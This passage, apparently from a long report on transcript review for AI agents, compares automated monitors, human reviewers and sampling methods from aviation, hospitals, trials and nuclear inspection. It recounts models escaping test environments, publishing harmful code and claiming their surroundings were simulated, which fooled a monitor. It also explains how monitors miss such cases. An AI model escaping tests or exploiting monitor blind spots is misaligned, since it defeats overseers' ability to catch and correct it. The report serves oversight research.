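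Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of a behaviour, but are very useful for estimating how common it is. In the example, though, the monitor flags about 5% of all transcripts, fifty times the true prevalence, so its count is useful only after correction with human labels.

### Anthropic's test on its own incidents

MALT consists of test runs, and much of its misbehaviour was produced on request. In September 2026 Anthropic reported how its monitors performed on the three break-ins by its models that it had disclosed in July. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access during the security tests, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the main public source of add-on software for the programming language Python.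 The others involved Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model.

Anthropic ran three existing kinds of monitor on the transcripts. Its cyber classifiers normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Auto mode, a setting in the coding tool Claude Code, checks an agent's actions before they run. The offline monitor, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, reads transcripts afterwards.

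| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged | Flagged after the model described the harm |

These percentages are shares of the steps in a run, so they aren't detection rates. One flagged turn is enough for the cyber classifiers to end a session. The offline monitor flagged about 1% of actions, yet Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

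The cyber classifiers' perfect record is weak evidence of good judgement. When they could see the instructions, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when they judged only the models' actions, they flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet. They would presumably flag a legitimate exercise too, and Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests because they flag so much.

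Auto mode has the opposite problem, because its instructions allow ordinary hacking exercises. Anthropic thinks the research model's run may have looked too much like one.

The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor relied on that claim and classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user messages, tool calls and tool results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

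Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In MALT, it made little difference for reward hacking but made the monitors worse at detecting sandbagging, which may leave no other trace. With Anthropic's research model, the offline monitor flagged the run only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. When the monitor was given only the messages, calls and results, it flagged nothing. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

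One sensible response is to score each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag it if either score is high. On these three incidents, that would have caught everything the offline monitor missed, but it would also roughly double the cost and raise the number of false alarms.

Anthropic paused some of its evaluations after the incidents and, during the pause, built a live classifier to detect aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incident transcripts, but it built them with those incidents in mind, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of failure. The offline monitor's mixed results are a better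 guide to how a general-purpose monitor handles unexpected behaviour, though they come from only three incidents.

### Routine monitoring inside laboratories

The large AI laboratories use their own agents heavily. They now scan much of that use automatically, and people review a small remainder. Anthropic described its system in an August 2026 risk report. According to a blog summary of the report (ai.rud.is, 2026), roughly half the tokens in the work of Anthropic's agents reach a monitor that reads both the prompt and the model's output. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers for manual review.

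Reading 50 transcripts at 30 to 40 minutes each takes 25 to 33 hours, less than one full-time job. Such a small number allows careful reading but leaves almost all of the screening to the automated stages. If failures were spread evenly through the agents' work, this monitor could catch at most half of them, however accurate it was, and Anthropic would need other checks to find the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring doesn't reach all agent use.

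Larger searches follow the same pattern. Anthropic first filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. People would have needed about 2,300 working years to read those at half an hour each. The scan found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, although Anthropic designed it after learning what such an incident looked like.

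OpenAI uses more layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which check a model's internal numerical states for warning signs, then a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) places this monitoring alongside fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, in which testers look for bad behaviour.

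Layers of monitoring reduce false alarms to a manageable number, but each layer can also discard real failures. If four successive layers each passed on 95% of the failures they received, about 81% would reach a human reviewer. A laboratory that measured only one layer would overestimate the share of failures the whole system catches.

Laboratories don't always have these figures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) said the company had not measured how well its checks on training environments worked. It also reported errors in the company's own monitoring processes. Anthropic considered these errors tolerable for the model being assessed, but not for more capable ones.

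A monitor can also fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered a safety filter had not covered conversations between its models and paid contractors. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and people who read 62 high-risk ones found no usable help for an attacker. The conversations were mostly short chats, not agent runs, but the same thing could happen to an agent monitor. Anthropic concluded that similar unnoticed problems were more likely than it had thought, and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. A monitor's accuracy on a test set doesn't protect against this kind of gap, so someone has to check that the monitor is receiving the expected number of transcripts.

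### How people and monitors differ

Monitors are usually much cheaper than people, but not always. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Hall and Thompson. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts and more than a million file fragments. Based on earlier figures, a person working at an annotator's pace would need 2,800 to 4,500 hours to read those transcripts once. At a specialist's rate of $150 an hour, that would cost $420,000 to $675,000, which is of the same order as the AI analysis.

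The comparison is rough, because the AI analysts also worked on the other files and could return to a transcript with new questions. They were clearly faster than people. By the end, METR was allowed to process 400 million tokens a minute, as much text as 1.25 million people read in that time. A routine monitor that reads each transcript once and returns a score should also cost far less per transcript than an investigation.

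Monitors are more consistent than human readers in some ways. Human readers tire, become less careful after a long run of harmless transcripts, and disagree with one another about definitions. Monitors don't tire, and a monitor that judges each transcript separately isn't affected by the ones before it.

Automated monitors repeat their errors. If a monitor accepts an agent's excuse in one transcript, it will probably accept the same excuse in others, and running it again won't help much. A second human reviewer is more likely to notice something the first one missed, although people share blind spots too.

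Training can improve or worsen how a monitor behaves. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted. When they used simple rewards, such as one for uncovering more concerning behaviour, Haiku learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

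Training worked better when it compared pairs of investigations and included models with nothing to find. The small model then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. These auditors question a live model instead of reading a finished transcript, but a monitor trained only on examples of misconduct could easily develop the same tendency to report it where there is none.

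People still have an advantage in finding failures that nobody has described. While labelling transcripts for MALT, METR's reviewers noticed agents hard-coding answers and agents recognising that they were in a test. Neither behaviour was on the original list, and METR added labels for both. A monitor that returns one score for reward hacking has no obvious way to report a new kind of failure. Asking a model to report anything unusual may turn up new problems, but it tends to produce more false alarms, and a person has to decide which reports matter.

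People and monitors can also work together. In an exercise by Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that were overtly sabotaging their work and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample. An auditor that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

How much a human reader adds to a monitor depends on whether the two miss the same failures. If a monitor misses 10% of failures and a reader of the same transcripts misses 40%, both miss only 4% of failures when their errors are independent. If the reader misses everything the monitor does, both miss 10%, so the reader adds nothing.

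Anthropic's incidents suggest that human reviewers and automated monitors share some errors. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude had regularly called the real internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. Its staff, unlike the offline monitor, knew that the model had attacked real systems, but they too had initially accepted its explanation. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had a similar problem with its AI analysts, which often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

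Anthropic also found that the order and amount of context matter. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool outputs from the incident without the preceding reasoning, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. It may therefore be worth having monitors and human reviewers judge what an agent did before they read why the agent thought it was acceptable.

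## What have aviation, medicine and nuclear inspection learned about sampled review?

Airlines and hospitals were combining human review with automatic checks long before AI agent transcripts existed. Reviewers study a sample of flights or patients closely, while cheaper automatic checks cover the rest. In some cases, researchers have compared what each method found.

### Observers in the cockpit

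In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer rides in the spare cockpit seat of a scheduled flight and records what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) recommends observing at least 50 flights for each type of aircraft the airline operates and repeating the audit every three years.

Auditing each flight takes a lot of work. Observers train for two or three days, watch no more than two flights a day and cover 10 to 15 in total, so an audit of 150 domestic flights needs at least ten observers. After one or two flights, they review their notes with the trainers. A small group from the airline and the pilots' association later compares all the records with the manuals and deletes any "error" that broke no written procedure.

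Two other channels run all the time. Software checks recorded flight data for values outside set limits, such as too steep a descent, and crews voluntarily report their own mistakes. Both need an event to trigger them. An official quoted in Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) pointed out that an airline has to experience unstable approaches before its flight data can reveal a problem with them. An observer also sees the flights on which a crew made a mistake and corrected it in time.

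| What happened | Observer on a sampled flight | Automatic flight data | Crew's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew did a checklist from memory and landed normally | Sees it | No trace | Unlikely |
| One pilot misheard an instruction and the other corrected it at once | Sees it | No trace | Possible |
| The aircraft approached the runway too fast | Sees it | Flags it | Possible |
| A dangerous event that occurs once in 10,000 flights | Almost never aboard | Flags it if it crosses a set limit | Likely if the crew recognises it |

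ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the UN's aviation agency, explains why even willing reporters leave things out. Crews develop shortcuts around clumsy procedures, and the shortcuts come to seem normal (known as "normalization of deviance"), so nobody reports them. Flight data can't replace the missing reports, because it shows how often and where an aircraft exceeded a limit but not what the crew did beforehand.

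The audits found much that the other channels would have missed. A later Flight Safety Foundation article describes results from more than 20,000 observed flights at over 70 airlines. Observers recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure, such as skipping a required altitude call, on 49% of the flights. Flights with no deliberate departures averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, and flights with two or more averaged 7.5. About 4% of flights had an unstable approach, and 87% of those landed uneventfully, so a review of outcomes alone would have counted them as successes.

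Pilots know the observer is there, so these rates may be too low. The FAA warns that pilots who think management is spying on them will give an "angel" performance. Observers therefore ask permission to watch, record no names or flight numbers, and never supply evidence for disciplining pilots. Some crews evidently relax, since observers have heard them discuss which procedures they were about to break.

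The samples are large enough to detect only common errors. By the rule of three, an error that doesn't appear in 50 flights could still occur in up to 6% of flights. An audit of 300 flights has about a 3% chance of including an event that happens once in 10,000 flights.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether anything has improved. In the FAA's worked example, unstable approaches fall from 16% of flights in one audit to 12% in the next, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. If each audit covered 300 flights, the margin of error on that four-point drop would be about five and a half points, so the airline might not have improved at all. Once the airline knows from the audit what to measure, it could get a firmer answer from its flight data, which covers far more flights.

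### A risk in plain view

Having several channels doesn't guarantee that anyone will combine the information from them. In January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) presents what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) learned about the warnings before the collision.

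Pilots and controllers had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. One tracking system had recorded about 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In another system's data, 49% of helicopters on the route involved had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

Broderick reports in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that a key FAA risk tool had identified no near-collisions among more than 800 reviewable incidents around DCA over three years. Part of the problem was that the agencies had no standard definition of a close encounter. A second tracking system counted 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet, but only 5.6 within 500 feet. Under another definition, the same airspace had several hundred a month.

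The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports another explanation from Price, that FAA staff mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time and asked whether anyone had broken a rule. An encounter could be legal and still belong to a dangerous pattern. A transcript reviewer who asks only whether each run broke its instructions could also miss a dangerous pattern, such as hundreds of agents each making a permitted change that weakens the same safeguard.

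Some of the missing information would have been easy to get. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says that the Army had no flight data monitoring programme for helicopters near major airports, and Price found that the Army's own safety reporting system contained no near misses for the area. If half the flights on a route exceed the altitude limit, checking data from five random flights gives a 97% chance of finding at least one that did. A very small sample is therefore enough to detect a failure that common.

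### Ten hospital records every two weeks

In hospitals, the patient's record is a closer equivalent of a transcript. The Global Trigger Tool is a method for finding adverse events, meaning physical injuries from medical care, by reading a random sample of those records. Under the rules in Griffin and Resar (2009), *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, a hospital picks ten completed records at random every two weeks. Two reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, scan each record for listed clues, called triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote to a drug. A reviewer who finds a trigger looks more closely at that part of the record. A physician who hasn't read the record then decides whether the findings count as harm and how severe it was.

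Reviewers have at most 20 minutes per record, so they don't read it from beginning to end. The tool is meant to estimate how often patients are harmed and whether that rate is changing. Griffin and Resar say it isn't meant to find every event.

Reviewing 20 records a month works because harm in hospitals is common. If a third of patients suffer an adverse event, the share in one month's sample will usually fall between 15% and 55%, which is almost useless on its own. A year's 240 records reduce the margin of error to about six percentage points. For a failure that affects one patient in a thousand, those 240 records would have only a 21% chance of including even one case.

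*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared the method with two cheaper ones on the same 795 patients from three large US hospitals known for their safety programmes. One alternative was the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems. The other was the Patient Safety Indicators, a program that searches the codes hospitals assign when patients leave. At one hospital, the researchers also tested a broader set of codes, the Utah/Missouri classification, and a physician-led team reviewed everything on file about each patient to provide a standard for estimating detection rates.

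| Method | Adverse events found, of 393 | Deaths found, of 8 | Detection rate at one hospital | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with the trigger tool | 354 | 4 | 94.9% | 0% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 4 | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Utah/Missouri codes | – | – | 46.6% | 9.9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The detection rates count patients with at least one adverse event. Reviewers found far more of these patients than the other methods did. The broader codes caught eight times as many as the narrower ones but also produced more false alarms. Staff at that hospital had voluntarily reported none of the events in the sample.

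The deaths are a reason not to rely on the best method alone. The counts for the three methods add up to 393 with no overlap, so the reviewers apparently missed four of the eight events that led to a patient's death. A program that found only 9% of all events found those four. Eight deaths are too few to support a general rule, but they illustrate how a weak method can add something important when it catches cases that a stronger one misses.

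The study has some weaknesses. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, paid for part of the research, and all the researchers had ties to it. The detailed review at one hospital also relied on records, so it couldn't find injuries that nobody had written down. Classen and colleagues note that researchers who observe care directly find more adverse events than those who read the records afterwards.

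Later government figures also show that staff reports miss a lot of harm, but they are less extreme. The US health department's inspector general identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, and asked the hospitals about 266 of the events. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 49% were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. TechTarget puts the comparable figure in a 2012 report at 86%, so hospitals seem to have improved.

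HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often didn't record an event because they didn't regard it as harm or because recording it wasn't standard practice. Inattention had little to do with the gap, since a more alert nurse would still not have recorded an event that the hospital's definition of harm excluded. Hospitals investigated few of the events that they did record.

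### How far reviewers agree about records

Another team might not match a nearly perfect detection rate from one study. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which people using the Global Trigger Tool agreed 83% to 94% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.65. In *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients*, reviewers using an older list of triggers had a kappa of 0.5 on whether a record contained any of them, which should be easier to judge than harm.

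Even trained reviewers notice different clues in the same records. In *Development and evaluation of a German Paediatric Trigger Tool (PAED-TT-GER)* (2026), two people reviewed the same 27 records. One reported an average of 1.7 triggers per record and the other 2.4, and only about 60% of the triggers were the same.

*Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* reports that an expert team found 34 drug-related injuries among 25 randomly selected patients. Triggers led the team to 10 of these injuries, and it found the other 24 only by reading the charts.

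A year later the same team read the records again. It found all ten injuries that had triggers, but missed two of the others and found two new ones. Triggers therefore made the reviewers more consistent, but less than a third of the injuries they eventually found had triggers. Agreement on whether an injury had occurred was much lower between different reviewers (kappa 0.24) than between the original team's two readings (kappa 0.74).

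Disagreement of this kind makes it hard to compare rates from different hospitals. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* describes a project in Sicily in which 71 teams reviewed 14,706 records from 44 public hospitals. They found adverse events in 6.6% of the records, compared with 33.2% of admissions in Classen and colleagues' study. Differences in patients and definitions may explain some of the gap, but the Sicilian project didn't measure how well its reviewers agreed, so nobody can tell how much came from differences in how reviewers judged the records. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of the causes of such differences.

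The Sicilian figures also give an idea of how much reading triggers save. Reviewers found a trigger in 37.9% of the records. If they had read only those, they would have skipped more than 60% of the collection, and at most about one in six of the records they read would have contained an adverse event. That is much better than a monitor with 57 flags for every real catch, but harm to patients is also far more common than serious agent failures. According to *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (2025), only about one trigger tool study in seven reports how often a trigger turns out to mean harm.

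### Checking every number in a clinical trial

Clinical trials went further than hospitals and for many years checked nearly everything. After a doctor enters a blood pressure or a side effect on a trial form, the sponsor sends a person, called a monitor, to the trial site to compare the form with the patient's medical record. This check is called source data verification. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* puts it at 46% of monitors' time at trial sites and 25% to 40% of the cost of a trial.

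*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* examines how verification affected the results of a British trial with 533 patients at 75 centres. The trial started without full checking. Near the end, its managers decided to verify all the data, which let researchers run the analysis with and without the corrections. The checks found discrepancies in most variables, but the errors were random and made almost no difference to the main result, how long patients survived. They had more effect on tumour response, which doctors have to judge from scans.

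Random copying errors in a large trial tend to cancel out, because they are as likely to favour one treatment as the other. A trial's sponsor can therefore leave many of them uncorrected and still reach the right conclusion. The same reasoning applies to estimating the average rate of a common agent behaviour, but not to finding one destructive run, because harmless runs don't cancel it out, however many there are.

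More fundamentally, full checking shows only that the form matches the medical record, so it would miss readings that a doctor invented and wrote in both places. A statistician who compares the data from all the sites has a better chance of noticing them. Real blood pressures vary from visit to visit, so a site where they hardly vary, or where far too many end in the same digit, is worth inspecting. This method, called central statistical monitoring, needs no travel and covers every patient, but it can't show that a particular reading is wrong.

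Sponsors now try to combine the methods according to risk. *ICH E6(R3)*, the international guideline for good clinical practice that regulators adopted in 2025, calls for sponsors to concentrate monitoring on what matters most for patients' safety and the reliability of the results. It allows central monitoring to reduce site visits and, in some trials, replace them. The trial in *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* similarly sorted its data by risk. Informed consent, adverse events and the trial's main outcome were high risk, secondary outcomes were medium risk, and everything else was low risk.

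Preventing errors can also be cheaper than finding them. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (2025) describes a COVID-19 trial whose sponsor could not send monitors to hospitals during the pandemic. From April 2021, an experienced coordinator instead helped each new site enter data for its first five patients. A government funder later asked for traditional checks, and monitors did them after treatment had ended. At first the sites chose which patients' records the monitors would see. A sample is a poor guide to the rest when the people under review choose it, so the check would have been more convincing if the monitors had picked the patients at random from the start.

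### A stated chance of catching a theft

Nuclear inspectors start with a numerical goal for detection, which other reviewers often leave out. When the IAEA began checking that countries weren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, its agreements referred to a "risk of early detection" without specifying how high that risk should be. An advisory group spent several years turning this into measurable goals and submitted figures in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

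The group identified four quantities that needed a value:

- the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material needed for one weapon
- the detection time, or how soon after a diversion the inspectors should notice
- the detection probability, which is the chance that they notice at all
- the probability of a false alarm

For low-enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Planners studying fuel plants have combined it with a detection probability of 95%, a false alarm probability of 5% and a detection time of about a year. An inspector can work out from the significant quantity how many items a thief would have to falsify, then use the sampling formula for a fixed collection to calculate how many to check.

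A thief can empty a few containers or take a little from many, so inspectors need more than one kind of measurement. Suppose a store holds 300 identical containers and the contents of ten make up a significant quantity. The inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a theft of that size.

| How the thief takes the material | Containers falsified | Containers to check | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
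| Everything from each container | 10 | 62 | Quick test for whether anything is there |
| A fifth of each container | 50 | 14 | More careful test |
| A twentieth of each container | 200 | 4 | Slow, precise test |

The precise test would detect all three thefts, but using it on 62 containers would take far too long and isn't necessary. A thief who takes only a little from each container has to tamper with 200 of them, so four precise checks will probably find one. The inspectors can therefore use a crude test on many containers and the precise one on a few. This calculation assumes that each test always detects the theft it is designed for, and it gets more complicated if the thief takes different amounts from different containers.

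Inspectors can check afterwards whether an inspection achieved its planned detection probability. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a model that estimates the achieved probability from data typical of IAEA inspections, including the number of measurements and their errors. It gives results for thefts ranging from nothing to two significant quantities.

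Besides checking items, inspectors draw up a material balance. They add what a plant started with and received, then subtract what it shipped and still has. The difference is material unaccounted for. The plant's operator supplies the figures, so inspectors measure some of the same items themselves and compare the results with the operator's, as *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016) explains. A balance can reveal a loss without showing who caused it or when. Similar bookkeeping would have exposed the deleted archive in the invoice run, because 40 gigabytes of files existed before the run and were gone afterwards.

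### Second opinions on old scans

Radiologists check one another's work with almost no extra effort. When a patient returns for a new scan, the radiologist usually compares it with the previous one and can see whether a colleague read the earlier scan correctly. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, the radiologist scores their agreement with the earlier reading on a scale of 1 to 4. *Quality care and safety know no borders* explains that the programme lets radiologists compare their performance confidentially with that of their peers.

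Checking old scans when patients come back for new ones is convenient, but these patients aren't a random sample of all patients, since many return because they are ill or their doctors are worried. The second reader also has an advantage over the first, because a faint shadow on last year's scan is easier to recognise when this year's shows a tumour in the same place.

Ideally, reviewers would compare each radiologist's reading with what the patient turned out to have. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* says that this would take too long and need too many people, so the profession settled for checking whether radiologists agree, which doesn't reveal a tumour that both readers overlooked.

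How often readers disagree varies with the study and the type of scan. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* cites a comparison that found major discrepancies in 5.8% of cases and minor ones in 21.1%. At that rate, a department that re-reads 100 random scans finds about six major discrepancies. The other 94 scans help measure the error rate, but staff learn very little from them. A low score can also feel like a reprimand to the person who receives it.

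Many departments have therefore moved to peer learning, in which staff submit cases that others could learn from and a committee discusses them. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes a department with monthly committee meetings and an explicitly non-punitive process. A department that relies on chosen cases can no longer estimate its error rate, because if submissions double, radiologists may be making more mistakes or becoming more willing to discuss them. The department in the study still selected some cases at random, using its dictation software to prompt radiologists to submit them.

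### How far the comparison with agents goes

Nuclear inspectors' practice of stating a detection goal is the easiest to copy. A developer could aim, for example, for a 90% chance of noticing a failure that occurs in at least one run in 1,000, and calculate how many transcripts to read. But an inspector can work out the minimum number of items someone would have to falsify to divert enough material for a weapon. Developers have no similar basis for setting a minimum number of bad runs, so they have to choose a failure rate and justify it.

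Agent review may also require a higher probability of detection than nuclear inspection does. Nuclear inspection is partly meant to deter, and an even chance of being caught might be enough to deter a government with a lot to lose, but it wouldn't prevent an agent from deleting an archive by mistake.

Triggers are also a good way to direct attention when reviewing agent transcripts, and some of the best would be simple, such as a delete command or an unexpected network connection. Hospital lists draw on experience dating back to 1974, when researchers introduced the idea, and the current tool has about 50 triggers. Yet triggers missed most of the drug injuries in the study of older patients. People have studied long agent runs for only a few years, and researchers counting refusals on Cybench had to widen their definition while checking their results. A team that reads only triggered transcripts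 will have trouble discovering that its list is incomplete.

The older industries also have more time to collect samples. An airline can repeat an audit after three years because its aircraft and checklists will be much the same, and a hospital can combine small samples collected over a year. UK AISI's set of 6,390 transcripts included nine models released within 15 months. By the time a team has read enough transcripts to estimate one model's failure rate, its users may have switched to the next model. Changing the instructions or tools can also alter the rate, even if the model stays the same.

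The three fields also differ in how independent the records are of the people under review. A flight recorder doesn't depend on the pilot's account, and IAEA inspectors take their own measurements rather than rely on the operator's. Hospital charts are less independent because the staff whose care is under review write the notes, but laboratory results and drug orders provide a partial check.

A transcript also mixes sources. The agent writes its reasoning and final claim, while the tool outputs usually come from other software. In some ways this is better evidence than a hospital chart, because the software logs every command whether or not the agent mentions it. But the agent's own account is the easiest part to read, and it can mislead. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which misled both a monitor and, at first, Anthropic's staff. A nuclear inspector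 would treat such a statement as the operator's declaration and would want an independent measurement before accepting it.

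## How should limited human reading be divided among transcripts?

Teams that review agents must decide in advance which transcripts to read, as auditors in older industries do with flights, records or containers. In an invented collection of 100,000 transcripts, 1,100 contain an unauthorised deletion. A team wants to estimate how many transcripts contain one, and it can read 1,500, which takes about 750 hours at half an hour each. The example assumes for now that the readers recognise every deletion they see.

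### Random samples and strata

The simplest design is to draw all 1,500 transcripts at random. If *N* is the number of transcripts in the collection, *n* the number read and *x* the number of failures found, then

estimated failures = *N* × *x*/*n*

On average the sample contains 16 or 17 deletions, and each one adds 67 to the estimate. The 95% margin of error is about 530 either way, so the team could easily report 600 or 1,600. The design is inefficient, but it requires no theory about where failures occur. If someone later describes a new kind of failure, the team can use the same 1,500 transcripts to estimate how common it is.

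In stratified sampling, the team first divides the collection into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It estimates the failures in each stratum separately and adds them up:

estimated failures = sum over strata of *N*ₕ × *x*ₕ/*n*ₕ

Suppose 10,000 of the runs are unusually long and contain 600 of the deletions, while the other 90,000 contain 500. Proportional allocation divides the reading in proportion to the size of each stratum, so the team reads 150 long runs and 1,350 others. The margin of error falls only from 530 to 520, because the sample still contains about 16 deletions.

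Proportional strata are more useful for making sure a small group appears at all. If only 100 of the 100,000 runs used a particular tool, a simple random sample of 1,500 has a 22% chance of including none of them.

The margin shrinks more if the team reads a larger share of the transcripts in strata where failures are common. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, makes each stratum's share of the reading proportional to *N*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), where *p*ₕ is the prevalence in that stratum. In the example, it assigns about 390 reads to the long runs and reduces the margin to 460. But the team doesn't know *p*ₕ. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider the rule generally infeasible for checking deployed models, because estimating the variation within each stratum would take many human labels.

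### Reading some transcripts more often than others

A rough guess can work almost as well as the exact rule. Suppose the team suspects that deletions are more common in long runs, so it reads 500 long runs and 1,000 others. If it finds 30 deletions in the long runs and 6 in the rest, the margin is again about 460.

The team can't simply divide 36 by 1,500, because that gives a prevalence of 2.4%, more than twice the true figure. It read one long run in 20 and one other run in 90, so each deletion in a long run has to count as 20 and each of the others as 90. The estimate is then 30 × 20 + 6 × 90 = 1,140. In general, if a transcript had a probability π of being read, each failure found counts as 1/π:

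estimated failures = sum of 1/π over all the failures found

The same formula works when every transcript has its own probability of being read, for example one that rises with a monitor's score. The team must record the probabilities, and none can be zero. If it never reads transcripts with a score of 0, weighting cannot account for the failures among them. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a single failure found in a group read at a rate of one in 1,000 adds 1,000 to the estimate.

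Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested such designs on six sets of classifier mistakes, using scores such as the classifier's own uncertainty to decide which cases people should label. On handwritten digits, where 1% of the classifier's answers were wrong, 100 labels chosen with both strata and weights gave about as accurate an estimate as 900 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, weights alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores gave too much weight to the wrong cases, but adding strata made the design better than random sampling. Classifier mistakes are simpler than agent failures, so the ninefold gain may not carry over to transcripts. The results still suggest using strata as a safeguard when nobody knows how good the scores are.

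### Practical rules for choosing

Before a team has a monitor or a written definition, it can select transcripts by simpler signs. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at features such as these:

| Transcripts to select | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Successes with suspiciously few steps | The agent found a shortcut |
| Runs close to a message or step limit | Faulty tools or a badly designed task |
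| Runs with tool errors, or that ran out of tokens | The environment stopped the agent from finishing |
| Very high or low scores, and scores near the pass mark | The grader made a mistake |
| Tasks with very different scores on repeated attempts | Success depends on luck or an unstable environment |
| Failures on tasks the model should have solved | The agent refused or a tool was broken |

One recommendation is to read more of any rare category that matters a lot, such as conversations about mental health crises, even if it makes up only 5% of the total. When only one moment in a run is suspicious, reading about five turns before and after it can be more helpful than reading the whole transcript.

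A rule about tool errors would have selected the invoice run because of its disk-full message. If the disk had instead been slow and the agent had deleted the archive to speed things up, no rule in the table would have selected the run, which passed its tests after an ordinary number of steps.

To estimate how common a problem is from transcripts selected by a rule, the team has to treat the runs that match the rule as a stratum. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 runs succeeded in fewer than five steps. The team can read 200 of those 2,000 at random, give each a weight of ten, and sample the other 98,000 runs separately. This takes little more effort than picking the 200 most interesting runs, and the results can be used in the estimate.

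### A monitor first, then people

In a two-phase design, a cheap but fallible check covers every transcript, and people apply a more accurate check to a sample. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Tenenbein, who worked out how to divide a budget between the two phases.

Suppose a monitor flags 5,000 of the 100,000 transcripts. It catches 1,000 of the deletions and misses 100, though the team doesn't know either number. The team reads 500 flagged transcripts and 1,000 unflagged ones, all chosen at random. It confirms 100 deletions among the flagged transcripts and finds none among the unflagged ones.

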